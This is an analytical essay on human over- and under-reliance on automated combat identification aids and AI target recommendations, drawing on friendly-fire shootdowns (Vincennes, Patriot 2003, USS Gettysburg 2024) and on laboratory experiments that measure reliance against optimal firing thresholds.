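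This account is persuasive about the Army's air defence branch, but it is weaker evidence about the particular crews. The general who requested the study, Michael Vane, had already diagnosed an "absolute trust in automation". He wanted to know how the branch had reached that point and did not ask for another reconstruction of the shootdowns. Hawley's team read the classified inquiries, interviewed people and observed training, and its findings matched the general's concerns. Because the study started from his diagnosis, it is a poor test of whether he was right. The Defense Science Board's view carries some extra weight because its task force finished work in June 2004, before Hawley's team briefed its conclusions that October. But the Board also warned that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

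The crews certainly relied on a classification that was less reliable than they thought, but it is much less clear that they ignored good evidence against it or skipped a check they could have made, as the charge of bias implies. The Board found that links between Patriot and other air defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. A crew with a wrong label, no IFF reply and no second radar picture may have had little evidence that the software was wrong.

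### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

Early on 22 December 2024, F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. American forces had just attacked targets in Yemen, and the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country, had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than expected. The Gettysburg, which directed air defence for the carrier's group, fired a missile at each of two Super Hornets. The first missile destroyed its target as the two crew members ejected or just after, and both survived. The second missed by one or two aircraft lengths. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which summarizes the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

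The Gettysburg's screens showed the jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew took them for cruise missiles. Observers on the ship also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. Neither Air Force Times nor TWZ explains how the identification changed from "unknown" to cruise missile, or whether a person or the software changed it.

Several sailors told investigators that the ship's IFF had failed intermittently. Old replies stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies did not appear, and replies failed to match the radar tracks that ships in the group shared. Link 16, the data link that might have shown the jets' own reports of their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. On the night of the shootdown, it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the Gettysburg fired at 11:25 p.m. The cruiser's main radar had covered less of the sky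 than usual until shortly before the ship fired, because a helicopter was landing on it. The early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble.

Many of the ship's sailors knew that IFF was unreliable, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had taken over in the command centre while the jets were returning, and its members did not know about the fault. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. This is the clearest calibration failure of the three cases, because the equipment had deteriorated but the watch trusted it as much as before. The "unknown" label was correct, but the watch did not realize that a friendly jet could look exactly like a hostile missile on their screens.

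The Navy's findings partly support an explanation based on trust. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports, in paraphrase, that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. It also reports that investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to shoot they judged wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), names three causes: too little training together, too little cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not speak up firmly enough when something was wrong. The summary mentions neither trust nor IFF.

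Some people in the group had the right information at about the time of the shots. At 11:25 the group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Then somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire. Trust in the ship's screens can help explain the first shot but not the delay after these warnings, which more likely came from confusion and poor communication.

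### The cases side by side

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the system showed** | A climbing aircraft with a Mode 3 code, and one stray Mode 2 reply | An anti-radiation missile; a ballistic missile | Unknown tracks |
| **What the crew believed** | An F-14 was diving at the ship | Missiles were attacking | Cruise missiles were attacking, and all friendly aircraft had landed |
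| **What was true** | An airliner was climbing in its corridor | A Tornado and an F/A-18 were flying home | F/A-18s were returning to their carrier |
| **Evidence that existed but did not affect the decision** | Altitude on the consoles; continuing Mode 3 replies | Earlier tests in which Patriot misclassified tracks | Known IFF faults; friendly markings that others in the group could see |
| **What the crew relied on too much** | One IFF reply and one another's reports | The software's classification | The belief that IFF and Link 16 were working |

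The Patriot column is the least certain because the full inquiries are classified and the public summaries do not describe what each crew's screen showed second by second.

Three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026 cannot yet go in the table because the cause is not established. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* cites unnamed sources who called it a "Kuwaiti friendly fire incident". Even if they are right, that does not explain why Kuwaiti forces fired, so the losses are not evidence for or against the idea that someone trusted a machine too much.

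### Could something else explain the mistakes?

Stress and expectation can explain why sailors on the Vincennes reported the opposite of what their machine displayed, but too much trust in the machine cannot. The captain had about four minutes' warning of a possible air threat. During that time one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship heeled sharply as it turned at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear. Intelligence had warned of an unusual attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas the week before.

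Fogarty brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist because the crew's memories differed so much from the recordings. Crist's review says that what probably happened was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person already convinced of a story ignores data that contradict it and misperceives other data to fit. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because the main evidence for it is the mistake it is supposed to explain. The crew of the frigate Sides, who offer a rough comparison, faced the same aircraft in the same week and judged it non-hostile, but they were 18 miles away and not in the gunfight. A single ship is weak evidence, though the difference is in the direction that the stress explanation predicts.

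Stress and expectation may also have affected the Gettysburg's crew. Task & Purpose reports that investigators thought "physiological and psychological factors" might have impaired the watch team's understanding. The crew had good reason to expect missiles, because the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. That expectation becomes dangerous when a crew also believes that no friendly aircraft are still in the air, because almost anything on the screen then looks like an attack.

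Broken equipment is the most serious rival explanation for the Patriot and Gettysburg cases. If IFF had worked, the crews' trust in it would have been justified and the jets would very probably have survived. But even with the fault unrepaired, the Gettysburg's watch could have discounted the missing replies if the previous watch had warned them. The fault and the misplaced trust were probably both necessary in the Gettysburg case, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the blame. The Vincennes is different because Aegis did not fail, although its design made mistakes easier. Operators had to keep adjusting the range gate by hand, and the captain's main screen left out the one number that might have made him hesitate.

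Training competes less with trust as an explanation in the Patriot case, because much of the trust came from training. Training could also have made officers rely on the software by letting their other skills decline. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". Officers without those skills would have to follow the software even if they doubted it, and their actions alone would make this dependence hard to tell from trust.

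The Gettysburg's crew lacked training with other units more than with the machine. The ship had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Its crew took no part in planning that night's strikes, so they were poorly placed to know which aircraft would return and when.

Senior commanders also made some of these errors more likely before any crew saw a track. In 1988, internal directives in the Gulf required crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", even though airliners took off from there every day. Crist said he would have the directives corrected. The captain of the Vincennes had also moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him to advise him directly. That left a less experienced officer in charge of the sailors who tracked aircraft, and Crist thought it had removed a double check on their reports. In the Patriot case,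 Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode. In 2024, commanders reassigned strike jets to air defence partway through the operation. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors to object. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, later wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the group.

After accounting for these rival explanations, the evidence that trust in a machine was a cause is strongest for the Gettysburg. Such trust plausibly contributed to the Patriot shootdowns, where the Army's training would have encouraged it and it would have influenced the crews' decisions. On the Vincennes, the most direct evidence is of trust in people, since the adviser believed his colleagues and did not look at his console. A general instruction to trust the machine less might have helped the Patriot crews, but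 it would have been useless or harmful on the Vincennes, where the machine had the altitude right.

Warning a crew that equipment is unreliable may not help if their instructions still lead them to fire. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual which warns that IFF may be malfunctioning and advises crews to get other aircraft to investigate a contact that doesn't respond. If time is short, however, the manual says that the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who followed this manual could distrust IFF as much as it recommends and still fire on a friendly aircraft.

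### Why accidents give no error rates

Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in 2003 were against friendly aircraft, a rate Hawley gives as 18%. That rate depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired, so it doesn't mean that Patriot crews are wrong about one time in five. If Iraq had fired ten times as many and the crews had engaged all 90, the same two mistakes would have been about 2% of engagements. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties, so there was about one shootdown per 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen at least once.

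None of these figures shows how often crews accept a wrong label, because the public record doesn't include how many times the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile and the crew held fire. With two friendly aircraft shot down, crews would have accepted 100% of the wrong labels if the software made this mistake twice in the whole war, but only 1% if it made the mistake 200 times and crews stopped the other 198 engagements.

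If we treat every engagement as a decision to follow the software, the war produced nine cases of correct reliance and two of over-reliance, as defined earlier. The crews engaged every ballistic missile that threatened an area they were defending, so there were no known cases of under-reliance against those missiles. We don't have a count of justified overrides, so we can't say how well the crews told correct labels from wrong ones.

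That count is missing because a missile that hits a friendly jet leads to a board of inquiry, while a crew that rechecks a label and holds fire may leave only an uneventful log. The third Super Hornet that the Gettysburg targeted is a rare exception, and investigators had reason to look for it only because the ship had fired on the other two. Over 30 American surface warships had taken part in the recent fighting, according to TWZ, and the IFF software problem affected other ships too. Other crews may have seen a friendly aircraft appear as "unknown" and waited, but accident reports would not include such cases.

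Studying only mistaken attacks also makes it harder to identify their causes. Investigators who find poor training aboard a ship that shot down a friendly jet do not know whether training was any better on ships that didn't. They also know the outcome, which makes some evidence look much clearer than it did at the time. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown the Gettysburg's crew that the jets were friendly. To judge how easy these were to notice, we would need to know how much other information the crew had to attend to and how often similar signs had been wrong.

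Early accounts of an attack may repeat the crew's mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that Flight 655 had been diving outside its air corridor, but Fogarty's team found that it was climbing inside the corridor. Without the Aegis recordings, the crew's version might have survived, and researchers would then have described the shootdown as a reasonable response to a diving aircraft. Investigators can recover what a console displayed if the system recorded it, but they usually have to infer the operator's trust in the display from his actions and later recollections. In an experiment, researchers can measure trust before each decision. Because they choose when the aid is wrong, they can also count the errors that people catch as well as the ones they miss.

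## How well do people use an identification aid that is sometimes wrong?

Most experiments on combat identification aids date from the 2000s and 2010s. They tested simple aids, often on students, so they are weaker evidence about how trained crews treat a modern AI system.

Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and asked whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and others had an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse at all three levels of reliability, averaging 27% compared with 13%.

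These must be rates per opportunity, meaning that students followed 27% of the wrong outputs and rejected 13% of the right ones. They can't be shares of all slides, because the three aids were wrong on only about a quarter of slides on average. With a good aid, there are few chances for misuse and many for disuse, so the error with the higher rate may not be the more common one. The table shows what would happen over 226 slides if the average rates held for each aid.

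| Aid is right | Wrong outputs followed | Right outputs rejected | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 26 | 86% |
| 75% | 15 | 22 | 84% |
| 60% | 24 | 18 | 81% |

On these figures, students with the best aid would lose far more by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice, and would score about four points below the aid. Students with the worst aid would score 21 points above it. The real rates probably varied somewhat between the aids, but a general warning against over-reliance suits the worst aid better than the best one.

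A higher error rate when the aid is wrong doesn't prove that people used it badly, either. A student who can't decide whether a shadow is a soldier should lean towards the output of an aid that is usually right, and will then be wrong more often when the aid is wrong. It would be more worrying if students gave a poor aid as much weight as a good one. If an aid's two kinds of error are equally common, an output from the 90% aid should multiply the odds that the output is correct by nine, and one from the 60% aid by only 1.5. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, Kogler (2003) interpreted the results as suggesting that the students were not especially sensitive to the difference.

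### What "unknown" should do to the decision to fire

The aids in the slide experiment classified every slide, but devices for infantry soldiers usually identify only friends. Bryant describes a typical design, in which a laser on the rifle sends a coded query and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with aircraft IFF, no reply means only "unknown". If no enemy can fake a reply, "friend" is always right and a soldier should always rely on it, so all of the device's mistakes are among the unknowns. Telling a soldier that the device recognises 80% of friends therefore helps only with deciding how to treat an "unknown".

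Signal detection theory gives the best way to treat it. The soldier can also see the target, so let *L* be how many times more likely its appearance would be if it were an enemy than if it were a friend. Let *C*f be how much worse it is to shoot a friend than to spare one, and *C*h how much worse it is to spare an enemy than to shoot one. Firing is the better choice when

*L* × P(hostile) × *C*h > P(friend) × *C*f.

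The probabilities are those that hold after the aid's output but before the soldier considers the target's appearance. Rearranging gives the best firing threshold, and the soldier should fire only if *L* is above it:

β* = [P(friend) / P(hostile)] × [*C*f / *C*h].

Suppose 50 of 100 targets are friends and 50 are enemies. An aid that recognises 80% of the friends leaves 10 among the unknowns, along with all 50 enemies, so the odds that an unknown target is a friend are 10/50, or 0.2. If the aid recognises only 60%, it leaves 20 friends among the unknowns and the odds are 0.4.

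| Aid | Friends left as "unknown" | Enemies left as "unknown" | Best threshold, equal costs | Best threshold if shooting a friend is five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| Recognises 60% of friends | 20 | 50 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Recognises 80% of friends | 10 | 50 | 0.2 | 1 |

If both kinds of error are equally bad, a soldier with the 80% aid should fire at an unknown unless it looks more than five times as likely to be a friend as an enemy. With the 60% aid, that threshold drops to two and a half times. A better aid leaves fewer friends among the unknowns, so soldiers should be more willing to fire at them.

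### Measuring reliance against the best threshold

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands turned this idea into a measure of appropriate reliance in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). They calculated each participant's response bias from the rates at which the participant shot enemies and friends, then compared it with the best bias for that aid. A participant who fires too readily at unknowns is over-relying on the "unknown" label, while one who holds back too much is under-relying on it. Their work was part of a Canadian defence research programme that Bryant managed, and his closing report summarizes it.

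The standard calculation assumes that the evidence for friends and the evidence for enemies follow two bell curves of equal width. If *H* is the share of enemies that the participant shoots and *F* the share of friends, then sensitivity is *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and bias is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where *z* converts a share into standard deviations. The participant's threshold is e raised to the power *d*′ × *c*. Someone who shoots 95% of the enemies and 60% of the friends among the unknowns has a *d*′ of about 1.39, a *c* of about −0.95 and a threshold of about 0.27. They are slightly too cautious for the 80% aid, whose best threshold is 0.2, and too quick to fire for the 60% aid, whose best threshold is 0.4. Counting how often people follow the aid would not show this difference.

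A weakness of this measure is that the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Researchers can set the payoffs, but participants may apply their own values. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, found in pilot studies that people were so anxious about shooting friends that they were overly cautious, so in the main experiment they told participants that the enemy was about to attack an orphanage. A participant who thinks shooting a friend is three times as bad as sparing an enemy should use a threshold of 0.6 with the 80% aid, but a researcher who assumed the two errors were equally bad would score this as under-reliance. Comparing the same person's thresholds with two aids is safer, because going from the 80% aid to the 60% aid should double the threshold however the person weighs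 the errors, provided that the weighting stays the same.

Wang and colleagues found that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability for themselves, but once the researchers told them the true figure, they trusted and relied on it appropriately. The difficulty is understandable. If half the targets are friendly, about 17% of the unknowns are friends when the aid recognises 80% of friends, and about 29% when it recognises 60%. After 30 unknowns, the operator would have met about five friends with the better aid and eight or nine with the worse one, and chance could easily hide that difference. The operator would also have to find out what every unknown was, which may never happen in combat.

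Participants who thought the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but their beliefs about its reliability were not highly correlated with their reliance. Bryant's interpretation is that belief affects behaviour through trust. The same correlations could also arise if participants judged their trust partly by looking back at what they had done. The evidence that disclosure helped is stronger, because the researchers controlled what participants knew.

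Another experiment in the programme varied how the aid switched on and the form of its feedback, since simulated aids differ from real prototypes in both respects. These changes affected trust but generally not reliance, which is another reason to be wary of using trust ratings to predict behaviour. The team also compared ways of displaying reliability on the device, and the display affected how well people used the aid.

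### Do people shift far enough?

Even people who adjust to an aid in the right direction may not adjust enough. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* reports an experiment in which 28 soldiers looked for simulated human targets in day and night scenes, with and without automatic detection. The researchers biased the system's identifications towards "hostile", towards "friendly" or neither way. The system helped the soldiers find targets, especially at night, and they told friends from enemies better when it had cued the target. Their thresholds moved with the system's bias, but less than they should have, which the researchers call a "sluggish beta".

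A sluggish threshold can make a soldier either too cautious or too quick to fire. Consider a soldier who starts from a neutral threshold of 1 and moves only halfway, in ratio terms, to the best one. In the earlier example, where the aid is 80% reliable and both errors are equally bad, the soldier stops at 0.45 instead of 0.2 and spares too many enemies. In a second situation, nine targets in ten are friendly and shooting a friend is five times as bad as sparing an enemy. The aid leaves 18 friends for every 10 enemies among the unknowns, so the best threshold is 1.8 × 5, or 9. The soldier stops at 3 and shoots too many friends. Telling this soldier to rely less on "unknown" would help in the second situation but do harm in the first.

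Kogler tested the effect of reliability under more realistic conditions, with live ammunition. Twelve military police soldiers fired at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away, each visible for three or four seconds. Each round of shooting had ten enemy targets and five friendly ones in different camouflage. The soldiers wore tinted goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light. Kogler told them beforehand whether they would have no aid, one that recognised every friendly target, or one that recognised three friendly targets in five.

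With the perfect aid, nobody shot a friend in 180 presentations, though this is compatible with a true rate of one or two per cent. Without an aid, soldiers in the darkest goggles shot 68% of the friends. The 60% aid reduced this significantly, but in better light it made no significant difference. Although a query took 1.9 seconds on average, soldiers fired their first shot at an enemy about as quickly with an aid (3.3 seconds) as without one (3.4 seconds). They missed the chance to engage about one enemy in ten in every condition.

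In the dark, soldiers relied more on the aid than on their eyes, by their own account, and shot friends that the 60% aid had left as "unknown". Kogler calls this misuse, but it may have been the best they could do. The aid left two friends and ten enemies as unknowns in each round, so an unknown was five times as likely to be an enemy as a friend. A soldier who could not tell the camouflage patterns apart, and who thought shooting a friend was as bad as sparing an enemy, should have fired at every unknown. That would mean shooting 40% of the friends, which would be terrible in a real battle. A soldier who thought shooting a friend was more than five times as bad as sparing an enemy should have held fire instead. Either way, the aid's poor recognition of friends caused the problem at least as much as the soldiers' trust in it. Kogler reasonably warns that a less reliable aid might increase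 friendly fire, but soldiers did not shoot significantly more friends with the 60% aid than they did without one, at any light level.

The soldiers' ratings of how much they relied on the aid depended on the light but not significantly on the aid's reliability. This resembles the insensitivity that Kogler saw in the slide experiment, but it could also be reasonable, because "friend" was always correct with both aids and soldiers had good reason to rely on it equally. The survey covered the aid as a whole, so it could not separate reliance on "friend" from reliance on "unknown".

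People also shift their thresholds for reasons unrelated to an aid. In another Canadian experiment that Bryant summarizes, 28 army reservists patrolled a simulated village. When their instructions mentioned a general threat, they reported more hostile contacts. They mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies, but did not correctly identify significantly more enemies.

### When knowing about the fault does not help

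Bryant and Smith found a case where disclosure apparently made no difference. In each of two experiments, 24 volunteers, many of them students or employees of the research agency, guarded a checkpoint in a modified video game. Figures crossed their view one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot only the enemies. In the first experiment, a rifle-mounted IFF device and a handheld map of friendly positions both worked perfectly. With either aid, participants shot more enemies and fewer friends than they did without help, and neither aid was significantly better.

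In the second experiment, participants shot significantly more friends when the map showed positions that were ten seconds old, whether or not they knew about the delay. Bryant and Smith note that tracking systems of the time typically lagged by several minutes.

A soldier who knows an aid's reliability can judge how much weight to give "unknown". Knowing that a map is ten seconds late is harder to use, because the soldier has to work out where each dot should be now while the figure is still moving. The participants could have discounted the map and fired less, but Bryant and Smith report a strong bias towards firing. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone became more aggressive, because someone who always fires at a figure with no dot beside it will shoot more friends once the dots fall behind. The order of the trials may also have hidden some benefit of the warning, since everyone did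 the unannounced delay first and so had already practised using the late map as if it were current.

### What false alarms do

An aid that looks for mines usually errs in the opposite direction from a friend identifier. Because a missed mine can sink a ship, designers set the alarm's threshold low and accept many false alarms. Knocton, in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, studied how people respond to false alarms in an underwater mine detection task. When participants did not know the false alarm rate, the number of false alarms significantly affected their response bias. Participants who knew the rate trusted the system more and had a more consistent bias.

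This is encouraging, but a consistent threshold can still be wrong. If false alarms double while the aid still finds the same share of mines, the odds that an alarm marks a mine fall by half. The operator should then require twice as much evidence from their own inspection before calling an object a mine. Keeping the same threshold would be a mistake, though a different one from giving up on the aid after a run of false alarms. Only a comparison with the best threshold, like the one Wang and colleagues made, could show whether the informed participants were closer to it.

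Telling operators how often an aid gives false alarms might raise their trust in it because they would then expect those alarms. An operator who expects nine alarms in ten to be false has no reason to think the system has broken down when nine in a row turn out to be rocks, whereas the same run would look like a fault to an operator who had not been told the rate.

### Working with a good aid and a poor one

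Operators often have several aids of different quality. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, simulated ground robots searching an office building, with video that might show a terrorist, an unconscious civilian or a bomb. Participants worked with two teammates that could differ in reliability. They adjusted their trust and reliance to each teammate's actual reliability, but the reliability of one also biased how they saw and used the other.

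The size and direction of this bias depended on whether participants believed they were working with two people, two similar robots or two different robots. A poor aid therefore does not always make a better one seem worse, and may even make it seem better than it is.

An error by one aid is sometimes a good reason to trust another less. If two robots have the same camera and software, an error by one is evidence that the other may make it too. An image classifier's failure is a much weaker reason to doubt an IFF transponder, because the two work in different ways. An operator who doubts the transponder anyway shows what Lee and See would call poor specificity, because the distrust has spread beyond the aid that failed. Adding an unreliable aid to a console could then reduce the value of a reliable one, even if nobody ever followed the unreliable one's advice.

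Ross also found that after an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with a human teammate than with a robot that had made the same error. This is the opposite of what a simple version of algorithm aversion would predict, though people may be harsher on machines than on humans in other tasks.

### Do aids do harm below 70% reliability?

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, put the point at which automated aids stop helping and start interfering at about 70% reliability. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, tested whether this threshold holds for finding and identifying vehicles on a battlefield. The threshold changed with the type of error the aid made, the distance to the target, and whether the soldier had to spot a vehicle or identify its type. It was also inconsistent across measures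 of performance. The same three factors affected trust and workload ratings less than they affected performance, so people may not notice when an aid has begun to worsen their performance.

The threshold must depend partly on how people use the aid. In a task with two equally likely answers, an aid that is right 60% of the time still carries some information, so an ideal user would give it a little weight and do slightly better than without it. Such an aid does harm only when people give it too much weight, or when consulting it takes time and attention that they need for the target.

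The break-even point can depend heavily on the user. In the slide experiment, students on average followed 27% of wrong outputs and rejected 13% of right ones. At those rates, a student with an aid that is right in a share *p* of cases scores 0.73 + 0.14*p*. To break even, a student who would score 80% alone needs an aid that is right 50% of the time, one who would score 83% needs 71%, and one who would score 85% needs 86%. A more skilled person would probably reject more of the wrong outputs, so the real spread may be smaller, but a break-even figure from novices could still be badly wrong for experts.

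Reliability also means different things in different experiments. Kogler's 60% aid recognised 60% of friends, but it also correctly withheld the "friend" label from all ten enemies, so it was right on 13 of 15 targets, or 87%. It is therefore below the 70% line if only friends are counted, but above it if all targets are. The 60% aid in the slide experiment, by contrast, was wrong on 40% of all slides. A rule based on a single percentage can't be used to distinguish between these two aids, though a soldier should use them very differently.

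A good deal of pooled evidence supports the 70% figure as a rough warning that poor aids can do harm. But it would be a poor standard for accepting a weapon system, because an aid could pass easily while making most of its errors on friendly troops.

### From the laboratory to the field

An overall reliability figure is most useful when errors are spread evenly across conditions. *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (2008), a study of 60 command-and-control teams, starts from the premise that many failures of real systems are systematic. Suppose an aid recognises every friend in clear air but only 40% in dust, and a third of engagements happen in dust. Its overall rate is 80%, and a soldier told that figure will trust the aid too little in clear air and far too much in dust. The finding that disclosing an aid's reliability improves reliance therefore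 applies in the field only if the disclosed figure fits current conditions.

The Canadian programme had planned to use a field exercise to test its account of how soldiers identify targets, but according to Bryant, the researchers could not find one that allowed enough experimental control. Exercises are meant to train people, and their organizers were reluctant to change them to allow a comparison. At one exercise in Florida in 2008, the forward air controllers, who make many of the key identification decisions, were helping to run the event, so the researchers got no data from them.

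Among newer studies, Monfort's work weakened the general 70% rule, and Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, studied the link between accuracy and trust in the control of combat drones. How well people catch an aid's errors seems to depend heavily on the task. The students looking for camouflaged soldiers rejected wrong outputs at 5.6 times the rate of right ones, while the ratios in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues were only about 1.5. A student can look at the slide again and sometimes find the soldier, but a lay person has little independent evidence about the right price of a car. An operator reviewing an AI system's target nominations could be in either position, depending on whether the screen shows the underlying evidence and whether there is time to look at it.

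## Do military personnel accept AI target recommendations too readily or too rarely?

Writers on the law and ethics of military AI often assume that people will approve whatever a targeting system recommends. Shereshevsky (2026) objects in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that scholars have repeated this so often, usually without evidence, that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. Early experiments with cadets and serving personnel give the assumption little support. American cadets seldom followed wrong AI advice that they could check, and Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from an AI system than when it came from people. But these results don't establish that military personnel trust AI too little, because none of the experiments properly measured how often people rejected AI advice that they should have followed.

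### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and asked whether each one belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with feedback and no time limit, then judged ten more with some features hidden and only 10 or 7 seconds for each.

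After most of these ten answers, an adviser offered its own identification, and participants could keep or change theirs. The researchers chose at random whether to describe the adviser as a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and whether to say that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. They also chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right only about half the time. The descriptions didn't hint at this, or at the fact that an adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than one described as still being tested.

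Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, how often they did so depended on their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about the right amount.

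The switching rates alone can't support this account, because changing an answer is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The rate was 20% among people with the least AI background and 16% among those with the most, and it is hard to see why the first would be a sign of aversion and the second appropriate. Participants who did badly during practice provide better evidence. As their AI background increased, the share of their changes that corrected a mistake, instead of introducing one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. But few people were at the top of the scale, as only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

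Many participants also had good reason to want help, since the average participant identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly and guessing would have produced 2.5. For people who were close to guessing, following the adviser was reasonable and not a sign of automation bias. Participants who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every one wrong.

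### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

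The paper gives two figures for how often each group changed their answers to match wrong AI advice: 3.9% and 8.3% for cadets, and 9.0% and 18.2% for civilians. The two figures describe almost the same result with different denominators. The lower figure appears to be a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The higher figure comes from a statistical model of only the rounds in which the advice was wrong. The table relates the two by assuming that half the advice was wrong, as the study's design implies.

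| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which the person switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds with wrong advice, if half were wrong | 258 | 796 |
| Share of wrong-advice rounds | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| The model's prediction for wrong-advice rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second pair is more useful because it gives the chance that a piece of wrong advice will mislead someone. On either measure, cadets made this error less than half as often as civilians. The cadets' rate is uncertain because it is based on only about 20 errors, and the model's 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.

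Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the civilians got 52%. The model adjusts for practice scores and still finds a gap, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may have removed only part of its effect. The model doesn't adjust for country, although the civilians came from nine countries and the cadets attended one American academy. Nor did AI background significantly predict who followed wrong advice, which is awkward for the idea that lessons about AI made the difference. (The model looked for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey.)

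The two surveys were also three years apart. The civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The researchers argue that this matters little because identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. They are right about the identification task, but attitudes to an AI adviser could easily have changed between the surveys.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). It makes sense to give more weight to a well-tested adviser, and the researchers count the cadets' behavior as evidence of good calibration. But the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy in this experiment, so paying attention to it could not have improved the cadets' scores. Whether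 the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to the cadets.

These last percentages are useful mainly for comparing conditions, because the paper is inconsistent about how often people changed their answers overall. Its text gives 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians, but its summary tables give 14% and 23%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Cadets changed their answers much less often than civilians in both sets of figures.

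### What the 45% "algorithm aversion" figure measures

The same paper reports algorithm aversion in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, and concludes that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The figures don't support this conclusion, because the researchers seem to have counted as aversion every round in which the AI was right and the participant did not change their answer.

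In many of those rounds, participants had no reason to change their answer. An example screen in the paper's appendix shows an adviser identifying an aircraft as friendly to a participant who has already called it friendly. If the adviser is right and the participant sensibly keeps the answer, this method would count the round as algorithm aversion. A participant who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would score 0% for automation bias and about 50% for algorithm aversion.

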